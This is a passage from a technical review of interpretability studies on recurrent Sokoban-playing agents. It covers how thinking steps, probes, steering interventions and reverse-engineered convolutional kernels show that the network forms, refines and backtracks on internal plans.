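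Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found 13,702 cycles in the medium levels, counting any stretch of play that returned the game to an earlier state. Most began within the first five moves, and forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early cycles. They then replaced each cycle of $N$ moves with $N$ thinking steps. In 82% of cases, no new cycle started in the following $N$ steps. In at least 60% of the levels, the agent then passed through the same states for at least 30 moves as it had after the original cycle, so in those levels the cycle evidently only gave the agent more time.

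The network's hidden state changes usefully while the agent circles. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used a probe to decode the agent's planned box movements and measured how well they matched what the agent later did. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, improved by 0.96% per step during cycles and 0.60% otherwise, a 60% faster rate. A second measurement, which compared cycles with the same stages of levels without a cycle, gave 1.40% and 0.84%. Selection may explain part of the difference. If the agent circles mainly where its plan is still poor, the plan has more room to improve there, whatever causes the circling.

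In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues take the replacement experiment as confirmation that the network uses cycles to formulate a plan. It probably does, but this doesn't mean that it circles *in order to* gain time. An agent whose plan is still changing could set off in one direction, switch to another plan and come back. The agent did something similar in a level designed to have two equally good paths, where it took three steps to the right, returned to its starting point and went left. Thinking steps would remove such detours too, because the plan would settle before the first move. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle also did poorly, with an F1 score of 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. A more direct test is to make the penalty for standing still smaller than the penalty for walking, since an agent that only needs time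 should then wait.

Training could reinforce the behaviour in either case, because a network that happens to delay before a difficult push will solve more levels, and the reward doesn't depend on the reason for the delay.

### How the benefit changes during training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tracked how the benefit of extra thinking steps changed during training, measuring it as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. The benefit was already large after 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They suggest that the forced steps have less to add because the network's heuristics come to handle more of the easier levels, and because the network gets better at pacing when it needs to.

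A simpler reason to expect some decline on the medium levels is that there are fewer failures left to correct. The agent fails 52% of these levels after 100 million steps but only 23% at the end. That can't explain the growth on hard levels, where the network also improves.

In the separately trained agent that Bush and colleagues studied, the benefit of thinking steps emerged together with the internal plan. Every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, they measured how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps than without them, and how accurately probes could read its future moves. The two measures were strongly correlated, as one would expect if thinking steps work by improving the plan. But many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation is only modest support for a causal connection.

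### Other explanations

A warm-up effect may explain some of the benefit of thinking time, but it can't explain all of it. At the beginning of a level, the hidden state contains no information about the new board, and the recurrent layers may need a few passes to reach their normal working range. This would fit the peak at six steps and the concentration of cycles in the first five moves. But a general warm-up should take about as long on every level, whereas Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that levels requiring more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. Some cycles also occur in the middle of an episode, long after any warm-up, and thinking steps can replace these too. The fully connected LSTM also starts each level without information about the board, yet it gained nothing from thinking time. The hidden state is therefore at least partly settling into something specific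 to the level, and Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plan improves over the extra ticks.

Thinking steps might instead make the agent more cautious. An agent that merely delayed its first pushes would avoid some irreversible mistakes without foreseeing them. In newly solved levels, the agent placed the first three boxes later, which is consistent with this explanation. However, averaged over all levels, it placed every box sooner after thinking, even counting only the moves it made afterward, and it was far more likely to find a shorter solution than a longer one. Delay alone doesn't explain these results, so the agent must be choosing better pushes, though not necessarily by looking ahead.

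Better heuristics are much harder to exclude. Six thinking steps add 18 ticks, or 54 layers of computation, before the first move. Many useful features of a board, such as whether a long corridor is clear from end to end, need that depth because the network's filters are small. A network could compute such features gradually and use them to choose its move without representing any future actions. Depth within a move and computation spread over several moves are also partly interchangeable. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares recurrent Sokoban agents with two and four layers. The deeper agent starts with more complete plans, but the shallower one catches up within a few moves.

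The thinking-steps test can also miss an agent that plans. A ResNet keeps no memory between moves, so repeating an observation can't improve its play. Yet Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could predict a ResNet's future box movements from its activations with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as for the DRC. If the ResNet plans, it does so within a single forward pass.

### When extra computation helps in general

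*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason not to equate a benefit from computation with planning. It treats a policy as a program with a time limit. Suppose one class of policies may use at most $g(n)$ steps of computation on a state described by $n$ bits, and another may use on the order of $t(n)$. If $g(n)$ grows more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$, there is an environment whose optimal policy belongs to the second class and in which every policy in the first does arbitrarily worse. A second result is that a policy with too little computation can match the optimal one on every training task and still fail on infinitely many longer tasks. Both proofs concern only running time, so they apply to any program, whether or not it plans.

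The experiments cover 31 tasks and use networks that apply one recurrent block a fixed number of times per decision, which increases computation without adding parameters. The gains were largest in puzzles and in tasks that require handling several objects, and small in navigation. In Lights Out, where pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, ten recurrent steps solved 72% of the training tasks on a 4 by 5 board, while a ResNet with several times as many parameters solved 0.3%. But repeating a ResNet block instead of the gated one brought no comparable benefit, so the kind of computation matters as well as the amount.

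Ghugare and colleagues also estimated when in an episode computation matters most. In a task that involves moving boxes to targets, they let a network with one recurrent step choose $n$ moves and then handed control back to a network with five. The loss is

$$\text{VoC}_n(s_0) = v_5(s_0) - \Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^n v_5(s_n)\Bigr),$$

where $v_5$ is the value function of the five-step policy, $r_k$ are the rewards from the $n$ moves and $s_n$ is the state they lead to. This "value of compute" peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places. The Sokoban agent's cycles also come mostly early, when a mistake can do the most damage.

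More computation could help an agent by giving it better experience to learn from or by letting it represent a better policy. To separate these effects, Ghugare and colleagues trained one network on data that another had collected. The largest improvement came from giving the learner five recurrent steps, even when the network that collected the data had only one, so the extra computation helped mainly by letting the learner represent a better policy.

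However, extra computation doesn't always help. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained a policy to decide when to stop computing and act, with a penalty for each additional step. For example, if a tenth of states needed eight steps and the rest needed one, a policy that allocated steps perfectly would average 1.7 without losing any reward. Their policy averaged 3.3 of a possible eight steps across twelve tasks. It earned more reward than the best policy with a fixed number of steps on seven tasks and less on four. On two of those four, the best fixed policy used a single step.

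## Finding a plan inside the network: probes and interventions

Success rates and thinking steps can't show whether a network represents any of its future actions. To test this, Bush and colleagues had to define the agent's plan as something a probe could read from the hidden state. They expected the network to represent its plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it and the DRC's hidden state has the same layout as the board.

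### Two labels for every square

They gave each square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. A label is "never" if its event doesn't happen before the episode ends.

In the corridor below, A is the agent, B is a box and T is the box's target. Arrows show the direction in which the agent or the box moves, and a dash means "never".

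```
                       At the start      One move later
Board                  A  .  B  .  T     .  A  B  .  T
Agent steps onto it    -  >  >  >  -     -  -  >  >  -
Box leaves it          -  -  >  >  -     -  -  >  >  -
```

The agent walks one square and then pushes the box twice. After the first move, the agent's label on the second square changes to "never", because the agent is already there and won't come back.

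These labels depend on what the agent does later, so nobody can assign them from the board alone. Bush and colleagues let the agent finish each episode, then used the record to label every earlier position. Their training set came from 3,000 unfiltered episodes (about 107,000 positions) and their test set from 1,000 unfiltered episodes on other levels. The labels describe what the agent did, even if it was a mistake, so if a bad push blocks a corridor and the agent fails the level, that push is still the correct label.

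The labels are also incomplete. If two boxes will cross the same square, the label records only the first push. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who used similar labels, point out that box directions don't specify the order in which the agent will move the boxes, or how it will walk from one to the next.

Simple probes are especially important here. The trained agent always takes the action its network scores highest, and Sokoban involves no chance, so a powerful enough probe could in principle compute the labels by simulating the rest of the game.

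### How well the probes read the labels

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes of two sizes on each layer's cell state after the last tick of a move. A 1x1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers at that square and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five classes. A 3x3 probe also uses the numbers at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights.

Plain accuracy would be a misleading score here, because the agent never visits most squares again and pushes boxes off even fewer. If 93% of squares have the label "never", a probe that always answers "never" is right 93% of the time. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead, which Bush explains in an online summary, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the true cases that it finds.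 Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average of the five class scores. The probe that always answers "never" gets 0.96 for that class and 0 for each direction, so its macro F1 is only 0.19.

As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw observation, which tells them what is on a square but contains none of the network's computation. Averaging the class scores in their paper gives these results:

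| Probe reads from | Agent label, 1x1 | Agent label, 3x3 | Box label, 1x1 | Box label, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The 1x1 baseline is so weak that it never predicts "up", "down" or "left". Adding the neighbouring squares to the input doubles the baseline's score but only slightly improves the probes on the network's activations. Most of the information about what will happen at a square is therefore at that square's position in the hidden state, as expected if the network used a map with arrows on it.

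Bush and colleagues also tried other labels. Probes that predicted whether the agent would visit a square or push a box off it did only slightly better than probes for the directions, so the network evidently represents the directions as well. The 1x1 probes did somewhat worse when the labels were reversed to show which way the agent leaves a square and which direction a box arrives from. The attempt to read a timed list of actions, mentioned earlier, was another such test, and it shows that the method can rule out a hypothesis about how an agent plans.

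However, the baseline uses information from only one square or nine, while the activations at a square already combine information from much of the board. That mixing alone could explain part of the gap between the two. An untrained DRC would be a stricter baseline, because it mixes information across the board in the same way but has learned nothing about Sokoban.

### The decoded plan over extra ticks and during training

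If the arrows belong to a plan that the network is still computing, they should become more accurate with more computation. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and applied the 1x1 probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 of both labels rose over these ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network. They also measured the plan's length by following the chains of arrows that start at the boxes, and found that the chains grew during thinking steps.

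In his summary, Bush argues that an agent relying on heuristic lookup would have no particular reason to improve in this way. That is fair for a lookup that finishes in one pass, but a heuristic computed gradually would also improve. The score also compares the decoded plan only with what the agent later does, so it measures whether the network has settled on a plan. An agent that settled early on a hopeless push and stuck to it would get a perfect score. To know that the plan is getting better, we also need to see the agent solve more levels.

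In one set of handmade levels, a box stands next to a target in the entrance of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of these levels. It needed none for corridors 2 squares long, two for 10 squares, and three for 14. If the agent were only following a general rule against blocking corridors, the number of steps shouldn't depend on the corridor's length. The result suggests that information about the second box has to travel along the corridor before it can change the first push, although it doesn't show that this information takes the form of a route.

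As the previous section described, probe accuracy and the benefit of thinking steps rose together during training. Bush and colleagues had to train new probes for every checkpoint, because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes during training. For each checkpoint, they also measured how much the decoded plan improved between the first and the fifteenth extra tick, and how many more levels the agent solved with the five thinking steps. Checkpoints whose plans improved more also gained more levels. This is better evidence than the first correlation because it links the benefit to the refinement of the plan and not just to its presence, but general progress in training could still explain both the refinement and the benefit.

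### Steering the agent onto the longer route

To find out whether the agent acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues steered it with the probes' own weight vectors. To make the network represent class $k$ on a square, they added the vector $w_k$ to the activations $g$ there,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

which raises the probe's score for that class by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$.

The experiment used two kinds of level, each with a short and a long route. In one kind, the agent can take either route to reach the boxes. In the other, three boxes are right beside their targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. There were 25 designs of each kind, which rotation and reflection turned into 200 levels. Without intervention, the agent always takes the short route.

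At every step, Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" on every square of the short route. On the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over five probes.

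| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors succeed surprisingly often, and their success rates for the agent's route vary widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Presumably some of them disturb the activations along the short route enough that the agent avoids it, and these levels have only one other route. The margin over random vectors is therefore more informative than the success rate itself. This margin is large except for boxes in layer 1, where it is only about 25 points.

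The success criterion strengthens these results. The intervention adds a direction to only one square of the long route, but it counts as a success only if the agent completes that route and then finishes the level. When Bush and colleagues decoded the plan four steps into such episodes, they found arrows along the rest of the long route, on squares they hadn't edited. Arrows on the edited squares would prove little, since adding $w_k$ raises the probe's score there by construction.

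They also varied the strength of the intervention and found, as in the 2024 experiments, that very weak and very strong edits worked less well. Leaving out the "never" vectors also reduced success, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the two routes differently, and that avoiding certain squares matters more when it plans the agent's.

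### An edit to a later step that changes the present one

An intervention could make an agent take a worse route simply by disrupting it, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better. They used 200 levels like the corridor levels described above. Without thinking steps, the agent solves none of them because it immediately pushes the first box into the corridor's entrance.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers edited only the agent label on the entrance square, adding the direction the agent would move in if it walked into the corridor. At some layers and intervention strengths, the agent then pushed the box out of the way and solved levels it would otherwise have failed. This comes close to look-ahead in Jenner and colleagues' sense, because editing the label for a later step changes the push the agent makes now.

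The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's later step worked very well, but editing the direction of the box's first push did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. If so, an edit after that point comes too late for the network to detect that the planned push would block the agent's planned path.

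### Probes on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes on the hard Boxoban levels rather than on handmade levels with two clear routes, which are easy to interpret but mostly don't need a long plan. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming, and used all 192 numbers that the hidden state holds for each square. For the agent, they labelled the direction in which it will next leave a square rather than the one from which it will arrive.

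The probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, well beyond the 30 steps of a typical unfiltered solution.

Their intervention is also more precise. Adding a fixed vector changes the activations by the same amount whether the network already represents the intended move or strongly represents another. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

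$$\min_{h'} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h' \cdot p \ge \alpha.$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations on the square and $p$ is the probe's weight vector. The shortest way to raise the score is to move along $p$ itself, and the distance depends on how far the present score falls short, so the solution is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

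With $\alpha = 30$, a square's score rises by 35 if it is −5, rises by 10 if it is 20, and stays the same if it is 40. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. They report that they needed this method to get causal effects on hard levels.

They then measured how often the agent's action changed to match the edit. The average in the table below covers 24,000 attempts. The best case covers 8,000 positions, where a position is a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works.

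| Probe | Prediction (F1, %) | Causal effect, average (%) | Causal effect, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best case because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck. For example, it wouldn't push a box against a wall if the box later had to leave the wall to reach its target. This is a good reason not to expect 100% on average, and it suggests that the network checks a planned push against the rest of the board. But three attempts also give an edit three chances to succeed by accident. Testing random vectors in the same way would show how much of the 82.5% is due to chance.

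The edits' effect on the agent did not last. In a nearly empty level, the agent pushed a box along the imposed route for the four steps that the edits continued, then switched to a shorter route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this happens because they edited one square at a time, while the activations on all the other squares still encoded the old plan.

The 7.1% for the agent's direction is far below the success rates of more than 90% in the handmade levels. The experiments differ in many ways, including the network, the edit and the definition of success, but the most important difference is probably whether the agent was pushing a box. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the network's representation of the agent's path affects the agent's actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and the tests on hard levels didn't separate those cases. In the handmade levels,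 the agent was free to walk. Likewise, when the 2024 team gave the agent two equally good paths in a level of their own, edits to its direction reliably determined which one it took.

### Larger boards without the original output layers

Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to run the network on boards of sizes it wasn't built for. The DRC's recurrent layers are convolutional, so they can process a board of any size. The fully connected layers at the end can't, because they have separate weights for each square of a 10 by 10 board. The researchers replaced these layers with four probes, one for each direction, which estimate at every square whether the agent's next action is a move in that direction. A small formula combines the estimates from all the squares into one action. They fitted the formula on 3,000 levels to copy the choices of the original output layers. It matched those choices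 83% of the time on the same levels and 77.9% of the time on new medium levels.

They then tried the altered network on a large collection of levels made for human players, without any further training:

| Size of the level | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 squares in both dimensions | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| More than 10 squares in one dimension | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| More than 10 squares in both dimensions | 484 | 64 (13%) |

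In several sets, the largest level the agent solved had three to four times the area of a training level. On a series of simple zigzag corridors, it solved every board up to 15 by 15 but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how much thinking time it had.

This shows that the recurrent layers do most of the computation needed to choose actions, and that what they have learned isn't specific to the size of the board. It is weaker evidence about the probes for future moves, because the replacement uses only the next action. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the replacement disagrees with the original output layers about a fifth of the time and one wrong push can lose a level. The recurrent layers may therefore have encoded a good plan in some levels that the altered network failed.

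### Why a good probe can steer badly

On hard levels, the probe for the next box predicts almost as well as the probe for box directions (an F1 of 74% against 86%), but its average causal effect is only about a ninth as large.

Suppose that a network uses a number $x_1$ to choose its action. A second number, $x_2$, usually rises and falls with $x_1$ but affects nothing. A probe trained to predict the action may well rely mostly on $x_2$ if $x_2$ is less noisy. Let the probe's weights be $p = (1, 3)$. The smallest edit to the activations that raises the probe's score by 10 adds $10p/\lVert p \rVert^2 = (1, 3)$, so $x_1$ rises by 1. With the weights $(1, 0)$, the same increase in the score would raise $x_1$ by 10. The first probe may predict better, but nine tenths of the increase in its score comes from $x_2$, which does not affect the action.

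Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the earlier Sokoban probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan as well as to those that hold it. Directly editing the channels that hold the plan steers the agent better.

Researchers have found the same gap in language models. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes an extreme case in a 70-billion-parameter model. A linear probe perfectly separated the headings of coding steps from those of reasoning steps, but steering with the probe's direction to suppress tool use still left average use at 1.235. Steering with the difference between the two groups' mean activations left it at 0.235, and steering with a probe trained on shuffled labels left it at 1.755. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studied language models on medical questions,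 a probe's confidence about an example did not correlate with the effect of steering on it ($r = -0.002$).

Probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict which layer is best for intervention. In one of the speech-recognition experiments in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), probes worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, and the two were uncorrelated across layers. For another model and property, the layer rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. The mismatch was mild in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, where 1x1 probes decoded box directions best in layer 2 but interventions on boxes worked best in layer 3.

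To test whether removing irrelevant directions helps, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes in language models to directions in which a change strongly affects the output. The probes' median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), by contrast, reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between how accessible a concept is in a language model and how well steering works. Its measure of accessibility depends on whether the model's own output layer can pick up the concept. A newly trained probe can use any direction that correlates with the label, including ones that no later part of the network reads. The two findings are compatible because an ordinary probe doesn't test whether the network itself can read the information, which is what predicts control.

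### What a convincing probing study includes

These experiments suggest a fairly demanding standard for anyone who wants to show with probes that an agent has a plan and uses it:

- **Labels about the future.** They should come from completed episodes, and the researchers should test the probe on levels it wasn't trained on. At least one plausible alternative labelling should do worse.
- **A suitable score and baseline.** The score mustn't reward a probe for always giving the most common answer. The baseline should include the raw observation, and preferably an untrained copy of the network.
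- **Interventions with a control.** Random vectors of the same length should go through the same procedure. That includes any rule that counts the best of several attempts.
- **A strength chosen in advance.** Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the $\alpha$ with the largest effect. Choosing it on one set of levels and reporting the result on another would prevent the search from inflating the figure.
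- **Ordinary levels as well as handmade ones.** Handmade levels make an effect easy to interpret, and ordinary ones show how often it occurs in the situations the agent was trained for.
- **Effects beyond the edited square.** The rest of the decoded plan should change to fit the edit, and the agent should carry out the new plan to the end.
- **An edit to a later step.** To show look-ahead, the researchers have to change a move that the agent would make later and find that it acts differently now.

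## How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Probing the Sokoban network's activations can reveal a plan, but it doesn't show how the network computed it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) looked for that computation in the weights of the network they had probed a year earlier. They found that individual channels of the hidden state hold the plan in a form that is readable without a probe, and that the convolutional filters between these channels lengthen, stop and erase paths. They call the work a partial reverse-engineering, and some of the parts they haven't explained matter a lot for how the network plays.

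### The channels that hold the plan

The network's three layers have 96 output channels in total. The researchers inspected all of them and sorted them by hand:

| Group | Channels | What a channel marks | Correlation, all features | Correlation, board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 66% | 21% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 51%, including next action | 13%, including next action |
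| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move | See agent movement | See agent movement |
| Combined | 29 | A mixture of directions | 48% | 23% |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 77% | 71% |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing recognisable | 40% | 16% |

The correlations come from a check on these labels, in which the researchers fitted a linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 features. Five features describe the present board, such as where the boxes are. The other twelve describe the future, with three for each of the four directions: where a box will move that way, where the agent will move that way, and whether this is the agent's next action. For the box-movement channels, the predictions correlate much better with the real activations when the regression includes the future features, so these channels carry information about later moves. The unlabelled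 channels show the same effect less strongly, so they probably hold some of the plan too, in a form that nobody has identified.

A high activation on a square of a box-right channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. In some channels, a strongly negative value has this meaning, but for simplicity the description below treats all such values as positive. Together, the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels make up the 59 path channels in the experiments below.

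Each direction has several channels, partly because short-term channels mark moves up to about 10 steps away and long-term channels mark moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term. This division lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square, which the probes' labels couldn't represent.

Suppose that one box will be pushed right from a square and another will later be pushed down from it. The short-term right channel represents the first push, and the long-term down channel represents the second. Until the first push happens, the short-term right channel sends a strong negative signal to a gate of the short-term down channel, which keeps the second push out of that channel. The signal then disappears, and the second push moves from the long-term to the short-term down channel. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this by averaging the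 contributions to each gate over many squares where a push right came before a push down. The averages show that the signals have the right sign and timing, but they don't come from an intervention.

### Starting, extending and stopping a path

The first marks come directly from the image of the board. The encoder has no nonlinear step, so its two layers and the filter that connects them to a gate combine into a single 9 by 9 filter, which the researchers could plot. In the box-right channels, this filter turns a box into marks on the squares to its right and a target into marks on the squares to its left. The network therefore starts with short pieces of path at both the box and the target.

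Other filters lengthen the pieces. Their grids of weights, or *kernels*, are called *plan extension kernels*. Those that connect box-right channels to each other have a large weight that copies a mark one square to the right. This encodes the fact that after a push to the right, the box is one square further right and the agent can push it again. Other kernels copy marks one square to the left, which extends a path backwards from the target. Because these weights encode how a move changes a box's position, Taufeeque and colleagues consider them part of a learned transition model.

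The network adds turns using kernels between channels for different directions. For example, a right mark on one square can produce a down mark on the next. The turn kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes the network as first extending the plan in straight lines and then adding turns near walls or near squares where a path runs crosswise.

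These patterns are clear in the average of all kernels between channels with the same label, but individual kernels are much messier. Among the kernels that connect box-down channels to each other, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The average therefore describes the kernels' combined effect, and the irregular weights may have other functions.

Bush and colleagues had already noticed, using probes on their own DRC, that plans grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time. This is apparently easy to miss. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. The agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of Bush and colleagues' 11 main findings, but missed this one.

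Negative input stops the extension kernels from extending a path past the target or into a wall. For one box-right channel, Taufeeque and colleagues calculated what each source contributed to a gate. The extension kernels' positive contributions spread onto the squares of the box and the target, where negative contributions from the encoder and a target channel offset them.

### Choosing between two routes

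When two routes are possible, the network may mark two directions on the same square, although the agent can push the box in only one of them. The short-term channels for different directions therefore inhibit each other. A strong mark in one channel weakens the others on that square, so they inhibit the strong one less. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. It doesn't apply to the long-term channels, so a later push can stay in memory without competing with the present one.

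A small example shows how extension and inhibition work together. In this level, B is a box, T is its target, # is a wall, and p, r and m label empty squares.

```
.  .  .  #  #
.  B  p  #  #
.  r  m  T  #
#  #  #  #  #
```

The box can reach the target in three pushes by two routes. One goes right, down, then right, through p and m. The other goes down, then right twice, through r and m.

The following rule and all its numbers are invented for illustration, and the rule leaves out the network's gates and layers. At each tick, every mark keeps half its old value. It also receives half the value of the marks before and after it on the route if the box goes straight between the two squares, or a quarter if the box turns. The picture of the board adds 0.2 to both marks on the box's square and to the mark next to the target. Finally, each of the two competing marks on the box's square gains twice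 the amount by which it leads the other, or loses twice the amount by which it trails. Writing $R$ and $D$ for right and down marks, two of the five equations are

$$R_B' = \tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac14 D_p + 0.2 + 2\,(R_B - D_B), \qquad R_r' = \tfrac12 R_r + \tfrac14 D_B + \tfrac12 R_m.$$

Values stay between −1 and 1. We assume negative input holds all marks outside the two routes at zero. The calculation starts with 0.40 on each of the three marks that the picture supports.

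| Tick | Right on B | Down on B | Down on p | Right on r | Right on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |

On the first tick, the mark on r receives 0.10 from the box's end and 0.20 from the target's end. The mark on p receives only 0.10 from each, because a box going through p has to turn again at m. One tick later, this small advantage reaches the box's square, where the down mark leads the right mark by about 0.03. Inhibition widens the lead to 0.15 and then to 0.73, and on the fifth tick the right mark drops to −1. The extension kernels then carry this negative value forward to p, where it cancels the support from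 m. The rest of the losing route fades, and the agent will push the box down.

The winning route needs as many pushes as the other but has one fewer turn. This is better for the agent, which must take at least two extra steps to walk around the box at every turn. A preference for straight paths can therefore save steps even though the rule doesn't include a step count.

If we delete the last term of the rule, the two marks on the box's square settle at 0.87 and 0.90, and both routes stay marked. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same thing in the real network, using a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were about equally active at first, and within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes remained active. This is good causal evidence that inhibition selects the route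 in that level, but a single constructed level can't show how often the network depends on inhibition in ordinary play.

### Erasing a failed path

A path that grows one square at a time can run into a dead end, and the network then has to remove it. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about earlier work that led to the Sokoban research, describes a simple way of doing this. In that work, a recurrent convolutional network learned to colour in the path between two points of a maze. The network seems to put positive values on the two endpoints and negative values on the dead ends, then spread both along the corridors. When only one branch of a junction is still undecided, the network continues along it with a negative value if all the values that have arrived are negative, and a positive value if one is positive. The mazes have no loops, so the path that remains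 is the only one. The post bases this account on pictures of the network's output over 40 iterations, not on interventions.

The Sokoban network uses negative values in a similar way, but it also has to return to a junction and try another direction. Taufeeque and colleagues studied this in a 20 by 20 level, where a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and could continue straight or turn. It went straight because the kernels that extend a path straight are stronger than those that turn it. It then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall.

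At this second wall, the channel's output gate became strongly negative. In an ordinary LSTM this gate lies between 0 and 1, but here it can go down to −1, and negative values reverse the sign of the output. The forward extension kernels, which normally lengthen paths from the box, carried the negative value back along the failed path to the junction. This weakened the dominant direction there, so another could replace it. By step 28 the network had found a valid route.

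To check that the negative value was responsible, the researchers replaced it with a positive value of the same size. The network then kept the failed path, and its plan went straight through the wall.

They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels. In each case, a mark had lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. The intervention stopped the mark from weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative values in the short-term channels that they didn't filter out, such as competition between directions and heuristics against getting boxes stuck. The long-term result suggests that this kind of backtracking is common when a mark fades in these circumstances, but the test didn't measure how many levels the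 network solves because of it.

### From the plan to the next move

The box's path doesn't specify how the agent should walk. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, and one kernel from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel accounts for this by copying each mark one square up. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which build paths connecting the agent to the squares it has to push from. These paths stop at the agent and at the boxes.

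Four of the next-action channels, one for each direction, then pick out the move on the agent's own square. Some of their gates do this by subtracting box marks from agent marks. Four more channels take the strongest value in each of the first four and spread it over the whole board, where the output layers can read it.

After the agent moves, the network removes that step from the plan. The filters from the encoder respond to the new positions of the agent and the box with the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the mark for the move just made. The rest of the path stays in the hidden state, so the network doesn't have to plan it again.

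### Removing memory from the channels

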